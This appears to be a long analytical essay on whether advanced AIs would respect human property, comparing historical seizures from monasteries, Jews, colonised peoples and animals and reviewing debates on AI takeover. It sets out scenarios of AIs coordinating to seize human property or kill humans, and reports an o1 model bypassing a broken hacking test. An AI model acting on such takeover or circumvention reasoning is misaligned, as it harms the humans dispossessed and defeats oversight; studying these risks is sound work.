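In all three countries, most people outside the marked group kept owning, lending and investing. This counts against Assadi's claim that robbing any group frightens everyone. Dukes knew they would not suddenly become monks, and white planters knew they would not become Black, just as surely as an AI would know it would never become human. The line around the marked group did not hold for the Russian peasants, though. It roughly held in these cases, so they show that it can hold but not how often it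 does.

When seizures of property spread beyond the original victims, they tended to reach people or institutions close to those victims, or people who defied the government. By analogy, if AIs seized human property, the AIs most at risk might be digital copies of human brains, AIs that looked after human clients, and AIs that objected. These AIs would be natural allies for humans, but there might be too few of them.

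The people who carried out these seizures couldn't read minds. Planters and Tudor courtiers cheated, competed with and sued one another, yet they still excluded a group whose members everybody could identify. So even if Assadi is right that AIs will coordinate imperfectly, that alone wouldn't protect humans.

### Amazon and the ice cream seller

Filan raised another worry on AXRP, that future AIs may do business in ways humans can't follow, as dogs can't follow how a joint-stock company works, and may find it too much trouble to include humans.

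Assadi answered with the example of a man who sells ice cream on a beach. The man doesn't understand Amazon's corporate structure or the software it uses to manage its workers, and might not even after ten years of lessons, yet Amazon doesn't take his cart. In Assadi's view, people don't need to master the most advanced forms of trade to have property rights. They only need to understand basic ones, such as owning and selling, which ants can't understand. He added that both parties must have started out in the same system of property, and he thinks the worst seizures in colonial history happened where they had not.

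The example shows that a huge difference in sophistication need not lead to theft. But Amazon has other reasons to leave the cart alone. The police and courts would side with the seller, Amazon's managers could go to prison, and a used cart is worth very little to the company. The relevant comparison for AIs is an Amazon that also runs the police. The seller would then be safe only if Amazon's partners would punish it for robbing him, which again raises the question of whether they would see him as one of their own kind.

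German Jews met Assadi's condition. They had lived under the same property law as their neighbours for more than sixty years, traded with them every day and understood the system well. Monks and abbots had held land under English law for longer than most noble families. Sharing a legal system may make exclusion harder, since somebody has to change the law and persuade officials to carry it out, but it did not prevent the exclusion of either group.

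Filan and Assadi also discussed what would happen if AIs made several big leaps in their ability to cooperate. AIs that had missed the latest leap would be in the same position as humans, and AIs that had made it might expect to miss the next one. Many AIs would therefore have reason to fear a rule that protected only the property of those that had made the latest leap. They would have much less to fear from a rule that protected all AIs and excluded humans, and an AI seeking allies for a seizure would presumably propose that one.

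### Companies that mix humans and AIs

Assadi's best reply is that AIs and humans may not be clearly separate groups. He expects AIs to develop gradually, with different strengths and weaknesses, and to join organisations where humans also work. Present systems write well about history but struggle to book a flight, so he thinks people and AIs will need each other for some time. If AIs took over the economy this way, they would hold shares in the same companies as humans and depend on the same contracts, so there would be no separate group of AIs ready to seize human property. He thinks seizure is more likely if a powerful and sharply separate society of AIs suddenly met human society. This could happen if AIs set off an explosive improvement in their own software, which he gives a 5 to 10 percent chance.

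Companies with mixed owners and directors make exclusion more complicated, but a government can decide by law which ones belong to the excluded group. Many German companies had both Jewish and non-Jewish owners and directors, so a decree of June 1938 defined when a company counted as Jewish. One Jewish director could be enough, as could Jewish ownership of more than a quarter of the capital.

The mixture Assadi describes would also be greatest while people still worked. Once they were only owners, they would appear in companies mainly as names on a register of shareholders. To take their shares, the AIs would only have to change the register. The factories would keep running with the same AI managers and workers, much as the monasteries' tenants kept ploughing the same fields and paid rent to a new landlord.

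AIs could still lose from such a seizure if their own wealth depended on human titles. Suppose an AI bank has lent 50 to the woman with the plot, with the land as security. If another AI seizes the land and ignores the debt, the bank loses 50, so it has a reason to defend her title. Widespread lending of this kind could give many AIs a reason to protect human property. But the bank would lose nothing if the new owner took over the debt along with the land. When Henry VIII closed the monasteries, his government set up a special court to handle their property, and the court honoured many of the leases, debts and pensions that the monks had granted. Outsiders with such claims therefore did not necessarily lose much when the monasteries closed.

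## What happened to the property of colonised peoples?

The monks, the slaves and the German Jews all lived under the government that took their property. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress, uses an example of conquest instead. In a 2019 comment on the online essay *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, he imagined a prophet in a Native American tribe who reasons as Hanson does. The prophet sees that the European nations have laws for keeping the peace with one another, so he tells his people to register as a nation, sign treaties and rely on the same balance of power. Kokotajlo wrote that the prophet "would have been disastrously wrong."

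He repeated the comment in 2022, in a LessWrong discussion of Hanson's *Why not wait on AI risk*. He pointed out that European powers fought one another constantly and still divided much of the world between them. He expects that AIs could also compete fiercely, or even go to war, and still cut humans out of any deal they reached.

Kokotajlo is right that Europeans applied one set of rules to each other and another to the peoples they colonised. But some of those peoples lost everything, while others kept much of what they had for centuries.

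### One rule for the buyers

In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), Chief Justice John Marshall of the US Supreme Court described how the European powers that claimed land in North America tried to avoid fighting over it. Each government accepted the others' claims to territories their explorers had discovered. Each then made its own rules for the people who already lived in the territory it claimed.

Two land companies had bought land from the Illinois and Piankashaw tribes in 1773 and 1775. The United States later bought the same land from the same tribes and sold some of it to William McIntosh. People who had inherited the companies' claims sued McIntosh and lost. Marshall held that Indians had a right to live on their land but could sell it only to the government.

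The legal scholar Eric Kades, in *The Dark Side of Efficiency*, argues that this rule kept the price of Indian land low. In his example, two buyers want two one-acre tracts, which they can resell to settlers for $3 each. If they agree not to bid against each other, each pays 2 cents and makes $2.98. If they compete, the price rises to $1 and each makes $2. But if only one breaks the agreement, he gets both tracts and makes $4, while the other gets nothing. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so without a ban both would bid, and the tribe would receive $2 for its two acres instead of the 4 cents it receives from a single buyer. Kades based the numbers loosely on the record, in which tribes typically got 2 cents an acre or less for land that the government resold for at least $2.

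The tribes understood what the rule did to them. In 1793 a group of them told American commissioners that they were free "to make any bargain or cession of lands, whenever and to whomever we please". But this freedom gained them nothing, because the buyers had agreed that only one of them would bid.

AIs could do the same to humans without stealing anything. Suppose a man owns two plots, lives on one and rents out the other for 10 a year. If the AIs agreed that only one of them would deal with him, it might offer him 1 a year, and his title would still be valid.

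Miners in the California gold rush enforced property norms among themselves with hardly any government. Kades cites a study by the economist John Umbeck, which found that thousands of armed men in remote camps rarely fought and divided the ground into claims of roughly equal value. According to the Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, a polemical essay against government, the miners defended the claim of anyone who kept to the camp's rules and let others take over the claim of anyone who didn't. These norms did not protect the people who had lived there before the miners. California's native population fell from about 150,000 in the late 1840s to about 30,000 in the early 1870s, through disease, hunger and killing.

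### When settlers bought and when they fought

The United States nevertheless paid for most of the land it acquired. The Independent Institute puts the total at some $800 million by the twentieth century, or roughly 40 cents an acre if spread over the 48 contiguous states.

Kades thinks Europeans bought Native American land because war was expensive. In King Philip's War of the 1670s, New England tribes damaged or destroyed more than half the towns of Plymouth Colony and killed one in twelve of its adult men. George Washington advised Congress in 1783 that an Indian war could gain only land, which would cost less to buy. Kades thinks Europeans would have been more brutal if brutality had cost them less.

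The economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney turned this into a model in *Raid or Trade* (1994). Each side compares what it expects to get by fighting with what it could get by bargaining. Suppose settlers want land worth 100. They expect a war to win them 80 of it and cost them 30, so they will accept any treaty that gives them more than 50. The tribe expects a war to leave it with 20 and cost it 15, so it will accept any treaty that leaves it more than 5. A treaty could therefore leave the tribe with anything between 5 and 50, in land or payment.

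If a professional army cut the settlers' cost of war to 5, the settlers would insist on at least 75, leaving the tribe with 25 at most. In *The elasticity of force*, Wood (1992) tested this idea on American treaties and concluded that the government used its military strength to lower the prices it paid.

In the model, war breaks out when the two sides' demands add up to more than the land is worth. This can happen because one side is too optimistic. If the tribe expected to hold on to 70 instead of 20, it would demand 55, and the settlers would still demand 50. It can also happen because some people profit from the fighting. If the army has cut the settlers' cost to 5, and its officers would gain 25 in promotions and budgets, the side choosing war gets 100 from it, which no treaty can match.

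The record roughly fits the model. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* relays counts showing that treaties with Native American tribes far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, and that battles outnumbered treaties for the next three decades. After the Civil War the number of battles rose sharply, and Congress ended treaty-making in 1871. The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* explains that eastern tribes were mostly farmers whose land rights other tribes recognised, while the Plains tribes followed the bison and had less definite claims to sell. The standing army also mattered, because settlers who once had to fight for land themselves could now leave the fighting to taxpayer-funded soldiers.

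It is less clear that the army started the change. Reason dates the army's growth to the Mexican War of the 1840s, and The American Conservative dates it to the years after the Civil War. But Truth on the Market's summary of the paper, *Raid or Trade*, puts the end of the peaceful period at about 1830, before either date.

Counting treaties also makes the tribes look more willing than they were. Kades calls the choice between raid and trade a false dichotomy, because American negotiators combined purchase with bluffs, fraud, bribes and threats. The most famous removal, that of the Cherokee, began with a treaty. *Settler colonialism coercion and activism* (2020), a game-theoretic reply to Anderson and McChesney, argues that coercion undermined consent even where no war broke out.

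### The Cherokee won in court

The Cherokee did almost everything a weaker people could do to fit into a stronger people's legal system. In a 1791 treaty, the United States guaranteed them all the land they had not given up. By the end of the 1820s they had farms, mills, a newspaper and a written constitution modelled on that of the United States, and the richest families owned plantations and slaves. Georgia responded by declaring Cherokee laws void and applying its own to their territory. It also barred Cherokees from testifying in most cases that involved white people.

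In 1831 the US Supreme Court refused to hear the Cherokee Nation's own suit against Georgia, because it did not consider the nation a foreign state. The following year it heard *Worcester v. Georgia*, the case of Samuel Worcester, a missionary whom Georgia had sentenced to four years' hard labour for living on Cherokee land without a state licence. Chief Justice Marshall held that Georgia's laws had no force on that land.

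Georgia ignored the ruling. It kept Worcester in prison until the next year and went on giving away Cherokee land to white citizens by lottery, and President Andrew Jackson did nothing to stop it. In 1835 a small group of Cherokees, without their government's authority, signed away the nation's eastern land for $5 million and territory in the west. Most Cherokees protested, but the Senate ratified the treaty with one vote to spare. In 1838 soldiers rounded up about 16,000 people for the journey to what is now Oklahoma. By a common estimate, 4,000 of them died.

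The Cherokee had a recognised title and a judgment from the US Supreme Court, but nobody with enough force was willing to enforce it. Human owners could be in the same position if courts still ruled in their favour but AIs controlled the police.

### Losing land by becoming private owners

The tribes went on losing land after the wars ended. According to *Reservations and federal power*, the government forced the many Indian nations in the West onto reservations and then opened their lands to white settlers. It opened the reservations mainly through the Dawes Act of 1887, which let officials divide a reservation that a tribe owned in common into private plots, usually 160 acres for the head of a family. The government treated the remaining land as surplus and sold much of it to settlers.

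Officials held each family's plot in trust for 25 years, so nobody could buy or tax it. In 1906 Congress allowed officials to end the trust early for owners they judged competent. Many of these owners then sold their land cheaply or lost it to lenders and tax collectors.

American Indian tribes and their members held about 138 million acres in 1887, when Congress passed the Dawes Act to divide tribal land into private plots. By 1934, when Congress ended the policy, they held about 48 million, a loss of 65 percent. Many supporters of the act believed that giving Indians private property would help them. The courts did not stop the policy, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1903 that Congress could override a treaty with a tribe.

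### Princes and nobles who kept their lands

The British took control of India without replacing all its rulers. When they left in 1947, more than 500 princes still governed about two-fifths of the land and a quarter of the people. Britain had few officials in India and almost no settlers who wanted farms there, and the princes kept order cheaply. Peasants under direct British rule also mostly kept their fields, but paid heavy taxes on them.

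The princes had not always been safe. From 1848 the governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, annexed several states whose rulers had died without a natural heir, refusing to recognise adopted sons as heirs. In 1856 he took the large kingdom of Awadh, saying that its king governed badly. The next year much of the British Indian army rebelled, and some of the rulers and landlords who had lost their possessions joined in. Other princes, including the Nizam of Hyderabad, sided with the British, and Dalhousie's successor compared these princes to breakwaters in a storm. In 1858 Queen Victoria promised to respect the princes' rights.

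This is good evidence for the precedent argument. The annexations had alarmed people who had not yet lost anything, and the British decided it was in their interest to stop. But the people they reassured had soldiers and millions of subjects.

In Mexico, Hernán Cortés hanged Cuauhtémoc, the last Aztec emperor, in 1525. The following year he granted the town of Tacuba, and the tribute its people paid, to a daughter of the earlier emperor Moctezuma. Spanish kings later gave some of Moctezuma's descendants noble titles. Assadi explains on AXRP that this made the territory easier to run, because people were already used to obeying the family. Not every native ally lost out. The city-state of Tlaxcala, which had fought beside Cortés, kept its own government and much of its land for nearly three centuries.

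The Spanish Crown also had its own reasons to restrain its colonists. Indian villages paid it tribute, and it did not want conquistadors to become powerful enough to defy it. In 1592 it opened a special court for Indian cases in Mexico City, and villages constantly used the courts to defend their fields. Even so, they lost a lot of land to Spanish estates as epidemics emptied the countryside.

### New Zealand and Tasmania

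About 2,000 Europeans lived among roughly 80,000 Māori in 1840, when Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed the Treaty of Waitangi. In the English text, the Crown guaranteed Māori undisturbed possession of their lands for as long as they wished to keep them. The Crown also made itself the only permitted buyer of those lands, much as the United States had done. In 1848 its agent bought more than 13 million acres of the South Island from the Ngāi Tahu tribe for £2,000. The tribe spent more than a century seeking the reserves and other benefits it had expected in return.

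Settlers began to outnumber Māori in about 1858, and war over land broke out in 1860. The government confiscated more than 3 million acres from tribes it regarded as rebels, along with some land whose owners had not fought. It later returned or paid for about half. In 1865 it set up the Native Land Court, which turned land that groups held by custom into titles in the names of a few people, who could then sell it. Māori owned about 80 percent of the North Island in 1860 and about 40 percent in 1890, a loss of some 11 million acres, so they lost much more through sales than through confiscation. When a Māori leader relied partly on the treaty in an 1877 lawsuit, the chief justice called the treaty "a simple nullity".

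Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which colonisers gained by taking everything. British colonists arrived in 1803 and spread sheep across the hunting grounds of several thousand Aboriginal people. In the war of the 1820s and early 1830s, Aboriginal bands killed more than 200 colonists, and colonists killed at least several hundred Aboriginal people. The government, which paid nothing for the land, then moved about 200 survivors to Flinders Island (Assadi mistakenly writes "Baffin Island"), where most of them died.

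The colonists in Tasmania could have negotiated over land much earlier than they did, but they saw no need to. Assadi writes that negotiation was impossible because Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with, but George Augustus Robinson, a government agent, spent years travelling among the remaining bands and persuaded most of them to come under the government's authority. In 1846 some of the survivors petitioned Queen Victoria, writing that they were not prisoners but had freely given up their country to the governor, and that the government had not kept its side of the agreement.

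### Was total seizure rare, and was it foolish?

Assadi concludes that conquerors seldom took everything. The histories of India and Mexico support this, but his details are less reliable. He says that Hyderabad's royal family kept its lands until 1948. Hyderabad's ruler, the Nizam, did lose his state to independent India that year, but the British had already taken over his province of Berar in 1853 to secure his debts.

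He also recounts that the Mongols meant to kill the Chinese and turn the country into pasture, until Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax it instead. The story comes from Chinese accounts of Yelü's life, not from *The Secret History of the Mongols*, as Assadi thinks, and Yelü was a Khitan who had served the dynasty the Mongols were conquering, not a Mongol nobleman. He argued that taxing the farmers would bring in more than using their land as pasture. That argument would do little to protect the woman with the plot, since the land is worth 10 a year to her AI tenant whether she is there or not.

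Assadi's main example of a foolish seizure is the removal of the Cherokee. Thomas Jefferson had wanted Indians to take up modern farming, which Assadi says would have let them live on perhaps a tenth of their land and give up the rest. Assadi thinks the policy was working until Andrew Jackson abandoned it, partly out of racism. Other tribes then had reason to distrust the United States, which made the later Indian wars worse.

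Jefferson's policy was closer to Jackson's than this suggests. In 1802 Jefferson's government promised Georgia that it would obtain the Indian land in the state as soon as it could do so peaceably and on reasonable terms. In an 1803 letter, Jefferson hoped that influential Indians would run up debts at government trading posts and pay them off with land. He expected the tribes either to become citizens or to move beyond the Mississippi.

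Removal certainly brought the United States heavy losses in Florida, where many Seminoles refused to leave. The war of 1835 to 1842 killed about 1,500 American servicemen and is usually thought to have cost $30 million to $40 million, at least six times the $5 million promised to the Cherokee. It is harder to show that removal made other tribes stop bargaining, because the government kept signing treaties in the West for three more decades. Battles did become more common, as Assadi would expect, but Anderson and McChesney's model also predicts that.

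Even if removal was bad for the United States as a whole, it could still benefit the people who wanted it. White Georgians got the land, while taxpayers across the country paid for the soldiers. An AI that seized a human's land on its own would likewise leave most of the cost to others.

Filan asked whether partial seizures were irrational too. Assadi said they weren't necessarily, and described Jefferson's plan as a half-forced sale that was economically rational but unjust. His theory is therefore compatible with humans losing nine-tenths of what they own. The very rich could live well on the remaining tenth, but someone who owned a single plot could not, because a person needs a whole plot to live on.

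### What the owners who kept their land had

| People | Useful to the newcomers | Could make seizure costly | Standing in the newcomers' courts | Government held settlers back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian princes | Yes, as rulers | Yes | Treaties with Britain | Few settlers came | Most kept their states until 1947 |
| Tlaxcala | Yes, as allies and taxpayers | At first | Yes | Partly | Kept much of its land |
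| Māori | At first, as traders | Until the 1860s | Yes, but it weakened | Until about 1860 | Lost most of their land by 1900 |
| Cherokee | Very little | Very little by the 1830s | Yes | No | Lost all their eastern land |
| Tasmanians | No | For a few years | No | No | Lost everything |

These advantages tended to occur together, so five cases can't show how much each one mattered. But the Cherokee case shows that standing in court doesn't protect property if the government won't enforce the judgment.

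Humans with no labour to sell would not be useful in the way the princes and Tlaxcala were. Kades suggests that the French got on better with Indians than the British did because the French wanted furs, which Indian trappers supplied, while British farmers wanted the fields. AIs that wanted land and energy for their machines would be more like the British farmers. A few humans might be useful as the princes were, if other people still obeyed them and AIs found it convenient to govern through them.

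Colonised peoples could still do some damage in a fight, at least for a while. The historian Richard White, whom Kades cites, found that Indians and Europeans around the Great Lakes looked for compromises as long as neither side could get its way by force, and that Americans dictated terms once they could. In New Zealand, war began about two years after settlers became the majority. By this reasoning, an agreement between humans and AI agents would last only as long as the balance of power behind it, so humans would do best to secure better protection while they are still strong.

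Settlers also made land less valuable to its owners without taking it. Kades argues that they spread disease and killed off the game, which weakened tribes and gave them less reason to keep their hunting grounds. AIs could do something similar without intending harm. For example, a farm would be worth less to its owner if the data centres around it used up the water.

Humans would start with much stronger legal standing than any of these peoples had, because the courts would be human. The hardest thing to predict is whether anyone would restrain the AIs that stood to gain from a seizure. Georgia's politicians answered to voters who wanted Cherokee land, and Cherokees had no vote there. Humans would be safer if they still had votes that counted, or if most AIs had a reason to side with human owners against the few that wanted their land.

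### What if the newcomers start inside the law?

In the 2022 discussion, a participant, apparently Hanson himself, objected to Kokotajlo's comparisons. Horses did not build humans, he wrote, and humans did not start out serving particular horses in a society that horses ran. AIs, by contrast, begin as people's property and work in people's firms. They also have no law of their own to bring, whereas Europeans arrived with royal charters and courts.

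Kokotajlo replied with a story about Atlantis, an island with ancient technology that European explorers reach in 1500. Its cliffs make invasion impossible, so Europeans can come only as traders, craftsmen, servants and slaves. The islanders' religion lets them use European goods but forbids them to understand European ideas. By 1800 Europeans outnumber them 100 to 1 and run nearly the whole economy. Kokotajlo thinks it very implausible that the islanders would still be in charge, even though the newcomers began as their employees. He concludes that it matters little whether AIs start out working for humans.

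Something like this happened in Bengal. The English East India Company at first traded there with the Mughal emperor's permission and collected rents from a few villages under his law. It hired Indian soldiers, defeated Bengal's ruler in 1757, and in 1765 obtained from the emperor the legal right to collect the province's taxes in return for 2.6 million rupees a year, which it stopped paying within a decade. The Company kept private landholding. In 1793 it recognised Bengal's great landlords as owners in return for a fixed tax, then auctioned off the estates of the many who couldn't pay.

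The kingdom of Hawaii is a closer test of what happens to owners. In 1848 its king divided the land among the Crown, the government and the chiefs, and ordinary Hawaiians later received less than 1 percent of it. Foreigners served as the king's ministers and judges, and after 1850 they could own land. In 1893 a group of mostly foreign-born or foreign-descended businessmen and lawyers overthrew Queen Liliʻuokalani with the support of American marines. The United States annexed the islands in 1898 and received about 1.8 million acres of Crown and government land without paying for them. The queen sued for the Crown's share and lost in 1910.

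But the new rulers left private titles alone, including those of Hawaiians. The estate of Princess Bernice Pauahi Bishop, who had inherited much of the royal family's private land, is still the largest private landowner in the state. Many planters held land under titles that went back to the same division of 1848, so voiding hers would have cast doubt on their own. AIs whose wealth rested on human deeds and share registers would have a similar reason to leave those records alone. This would not protect people who depended on the state or who owned nothing when the division was made.

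## What do human dealings with animals show?

Hawaiians who owned land in 1893 kept it partly because the people who overthrew their queen held deeds of the same kind. Animals have never held deeds, although most countries have extended property rights to married women and freed slaves over the past two centuries, and companies have had them for longer. Pets come closest to owning property. American states let people leave money in trust for a pet, but a human trustee holds the money and a court can decide how much is enough. In 2007 the hotel owner Leona Helmsley left $12 million for the care of her dog, Trouble, and a judge later cut the sum to $2 million.

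People have kept property rules among themselves for thousands of years while leaving out every other species, and AIs might treat humans the same way. On AXRP, Filan said that people worried about AI would raise this objection to Assadi's historical examples, because they expect AIs to treat humans much as humans treat tigers, putting them in cages and taking their land.

### Why nobody hires ants

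Katja Grace (2023), who founded the research group AI Impacts, disputes an argument often made by people who doubt that AIs would trade with humans, which is that humans don't trade with ants. The argument usually assumes that ants have nothing people want, and that people could simply take it if they did. Grace thinks ants could do useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing pests off crops or carrying glue to a crack inside a wall. People can't take these services by force, since killing the ants yields only some dirt and a few crumbs.

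Grace works out what an ant colony might charge. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, so she guesses a wage of $5. A meat ant colony takes weeks to strip a small animal's carcass, and she estimates that it removes 70 grams a day. She estimates that the floor of a small cafeteria has less than 50 grams of crumbs on it, so the ants could sweep it for $5 a day. A human cleaner in America charges about $35 an hour.

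In her view, people don't hire ants because they can't tell the ants what to do or what they would get in return. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. If people could make ants even one offer, such as a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the kitchen, the ants would eat and nobody would have to poison them.

AIs can talk to humans, so the communication barrier between humans and ants won't apply to them. But Grace notes that ants can do many things people can't, whereas AIs will probably do everything people do at some point. She adds that a creature that can't communicate is useless in a way, so the treatment of ants may still show something about how the strong treat the useless.

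Honeyguides are a rough test of her explanation. In parts of Africa, these wild birds lead people to bees' nests. The people break open the nest and take the honey, and the birds eat the wax. Yao honey hunters in Mozambique summon the birds with a special call, and researchers found in 2016 that the call roughly doubled the chance of a bird guiding them. So people do trade with wild animals when the two sides share a signal. But the birds can't enforce the trade. The Hadza of Tanzania often burn or bury the leftover wax, which keeps the birds hungry enough to look for another nest.

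Grace's argument is mainly about services, and the woman who rents her plot to an AI has none to sell. She could still offer to get out of the way, as the ants could. Suppose forcing her off the plot would cost the AI 2, and the plot yields 10 a year. The AI would pay her up to 2 to leave quietly. Being able to talk would spare her a violent eviction, but the price would depend on how hard she was to evict, not on the value of her land.

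### Assadi and Filan on pigs

Assadi also thinks people don't trade with animals because animals can't understand an offer. He said on AXRP that if mosquitoes could understand one, people would give them fake blood in exchange for not biting. Filan replied that animals do seem to grasp the simple right not to be killed, and that people don't grant them even that.

Assadi answered that animals don't respect this right themselves. Wild hogs and cattle sometimes kill people, and he thought chickens would too if they were the size of dinosaurs. He added that he would not be at all optimistic about humans who carried out terrorism against AIs.

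Filan objected that the precedent argument never depended on how the victims behaved. AIs are supposed to spare humans because they worry about what stronger AIs will later do to them. By the same reasoning, people should spare pigs for fear that AIs will one day treat people as people treat pigs. Assadi conceded that people are not doing this.

Filan is right that the argument works only if other AIs consider a human's good conduct when judging what the seizure meant.

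Peaceful animals have not done noticeably better than dangerous ones, either. Steller's sea cow was a huge, slow, toothless animal that ate kelp in the North Pacific and harmed nobody. Hunters killed the last known ones within 27 years of 1741, when the naturalist Georg Steller first described them. India protects its tigers even though they kill dozens of people each year. It had about 3,700 tigers in 2022, more than twice as many as in 2006.

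But Assadi is right that killing a pig sets no precedent among people. When a farmer slaughters one, her neighbours don't worry about their own lives or houses, because the rules against murder and theft never covered pigs. As with Yudkowsky and Soares's hens, though, we can infer little from this about humans, who would start out as owners. The monks and the German Jews are closer to that position than any farm animal is.

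Assadi's other reply was that most people have never considered that AIs might come after them, whereas every AI will know that there will be later AIs. Filan pointed out that people who work on AI risk have thought about it a great deal, and his impression was that most of them still eat meat. This is only weak evidence against Assadi, because one person's diet has practically no effect on how future AIs will behave. Even someone who accepted the precedent argument could eat meat without worrying about it. AIs planning a joint seizure would be making a much more visible choice.

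He also argued that people want pigs in particular because hardly any other matter is as good to eat. AIs would have no similar reason to want human bodies, which make up a tiny part of the matter that humans control. Filan noted that people need things outside their bodies to live. Assadi's point counts against his own position on property, because it suggests that an AI would gain very little by killing the woman and quite a lot by taking her plot.

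### What protects the animals that people spare

In the UN's 2024 count, protected areas covered 17.6 percent of the world's land and 8.4 percent of its sea, and new reserves have since raised the marine share. In 2022 nearly 200 countries set a target of protecting 30 percent of both land and sea by 2030. Governments have tended to put protected areas where they cost little. A disproportionate share of the protected land is high, steep or remote, so few farmers wanted it, and fishing is still allowed in much of the protected sea.

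Animals that people want to eat have fared very differently. People kill more than 80 billion farmed land animals a year, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, and over 75 billion of these are chickens. Estimates of the number of farmed fish killed each year range from about 80 billion to 170 billion.

Farming has also taken much of the space that wild animals used. Livestock and other domestic mammals now weigh about 30 times as much as all the wild mammals on land. The conservation charity WWF tracks about 35,000 populations of wild vertebrates, which shrank by 73 percent on average between 1970 and 2020. This average counts each population equally, whatever its size, so it is not the share of animals lost. If the frogs in a pond fall from 100 to 10 while a herd of 10,000 deer stays the same, the average decline is steep, but 99 percent of the animals remain.

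What people care about explains part of this record, and what they would have to give up explains most of the rest. Whalers killed nearly three million whales in the twentieth century. A worldwide moratorium began in the 1985–86 season, by which time other oils had long replaced whale oil and campaigners had made many people fond of whales. Humpbacks and several other species have since recovered. Many people will also pay a little more for eggs so that hens can spread their wings, but few will give up eggs. In 2018, 63 percent of California's voters backed a law that gives hens, pigs and calves more room, although only about one American in twenty is vegetarian.

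None of these animals bargained for their protection, so they had no way to hold people to it. In 2011 Congress removed wolves in Montana and Idaho from the endangered species list, and both states opened hunting seasons that year. Animals don't own the parks they live in, and a government that needs the land can redraw the boundary. Hume's weak creatures were in the same situation, because they held their possessions only by permission.

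Humans who depended on AIs caring about them would therefore want to know how much the AIs would care, and how much they would have to give up to act on it.

### Would a little concern be enough?

Nate Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, expects that a superintelligent AI that cared nothing for humans would kill them. It could use the energy in living things, and if it built a shell around the Sun to collect its light, Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligence might also build a rival to it. Soares thinks cows survive because people can't yet turn the same matter into something more useful, and the remaining horses survive because people like them. By this reasoning, humans would survive only if the AI liked having them around more than it liked whatever else it could make from their atoms.

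Paul Christiano, who once led research at OpenAI on making language models follow human intentions, replied in the comments that Soares had left out the numbers. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Keeping Earth livable might slow its expansion by about a month. People would spend much more than a trillionth of their resources on goals such as preserving the environment, respecting gods they don't believe in and treating fictional characters well. A trillionth of the world's yearly output is about $100. If AIs cared even that much about humans, their concern could outweigh what they would gain by killing everyone.

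Spending on nature supports his claim about people. Governments, companies and charities spent about $130 billion on conservation in 2019, or roughly 0.15 percent of world output, which is more than a billion times as large as a trillionth. But this concern did not save the chickens, because people gain far more from eating chickens than from leaving tigers alone.

Yudkowsky (2024) argued in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that the size of the solar system is no reason to expect AIs to leave Earth alone. An AI that built a shell around the Sun would have to give up about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's energy to let sunlight reach Earth. The luxury goods billionaire Bernard Arnault had $170 billion at the time, and the same share of his fortune is about $77. Yudkowsky observed that Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford to,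 or pay $77 for your cookie if he can buy one for less elsewhere.

The amount that AIs would have to give up depends on whether they left Earth as it is or only kept people alive. Yudkowsky himself notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so that 8 billion people need 800 billion watts. The Sun's total output allows a comparison:

| Share of the Sun's output | What it would cover |
|---|---|
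| 1 in 2.2 billion | All the sunlight that reaches Earth |
| 1 in a trillion | About 20 times the energy people use today |
| 1 in 480 trillion | The energy that 8 billion human bodies use |

An AI willing to use a trillionth of the Sun's output for humans could keep everyone alive in comfort, but leaving Earth its sunlight would take over 400 times as much. One commenter pointed out that an AI that cares about humans a little may still not care enough to keep them alive. Once AIs had begun taking Earth apart, air and food would no longer be readily available, and an AI that valued a person's survival at $1 would not pay for a sealed habitat.

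Other commenters objected to the comparison with Arnault. He has given tens of millions of dollars to charity, so anyone who predicted that he would spare a little for other people would have been right. He can't give $77 to everyone, since that would come to more than $600 billion, but AIs would need to spare only one Earth. Humans would also be asking to keep something they already had, which is easier to grant than a gift.

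Yudkowsky answered some of this in an addendum. He meant that being rich doesn't give people a reason to spend money on goals they don't have, not that Arnault never does any good. If an AI did want humans to live, he wrote, the solar system wouldn't need to be large for the AI to spare them. He doubts that anyone knows how to build an AI that wants this.

He also gave a reason to expect some AIs to try to take all the sunlight. Companies make more money from AIs that persist with hard problems, so they will keep building more persistent ones. His example was OpenAI's o1 model, which in 2024 took a hacking test whose target had failed to start. The model found a mistake in the test's setup, started a new copy of the target and had it print the answer.

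Another commenter asked whether Arnault would kill his mother for $77 if other billionaires would find out. The commenter expected AIs to distrust one that had wiped out its makers for such a small gain. This resembles the precedent argument, which works best when there is little to gain. For example, an AI might have an even chance of becoming obsolete and be able to add one part in 2.2 billion to its wealth by taking Earth's sunlight. It would do better to refrain if taking the sunlight added more than about one in a billion to its risk of losing everything. This calculation applies only once AIs control most of the Sun's energy, not in the earlier period when humans still own most of the world's wealth.

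In the same thread, Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent, and he thought the most likely cause was conflict among powerful AIs. A month's delay would make almost no difference to AIs as a group, but an AI at war might lose to a rival that had not stopped to keep Earth livable. This is a particular problem for the retirement argument, which needs many AIs and so makes such conflicts possible. Property rules that kept the peace among AIs would reduce this danger to humans even if they gave humans no rights.

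Soares agreed that an AI might well care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he doubted that this would help the people now alive. People who set out to preserve nature might decide to end the suffering of wild animals or adjust nature to suit their own tastes, and an AI that was fond of humans might similarly prefer an improved version of them. Dog breeding gives some support to this worry. People love pugs, and have bred them with faces so flat that many struggle to breathe.

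Yudkowsky and Soares gave much the same answer in 2025, in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another online supplement to their book. They warn against assuming that an AI acting nicely 95 percent of the time is 95 percent nice and would leave people a decent share of the future. Assadi is more hopeful. He told AXRP that AIs will probably love humans at first, as people love dogs, and that Anthropic's Claude already does. Filan thought Claude was weak evidence about other companies' models.

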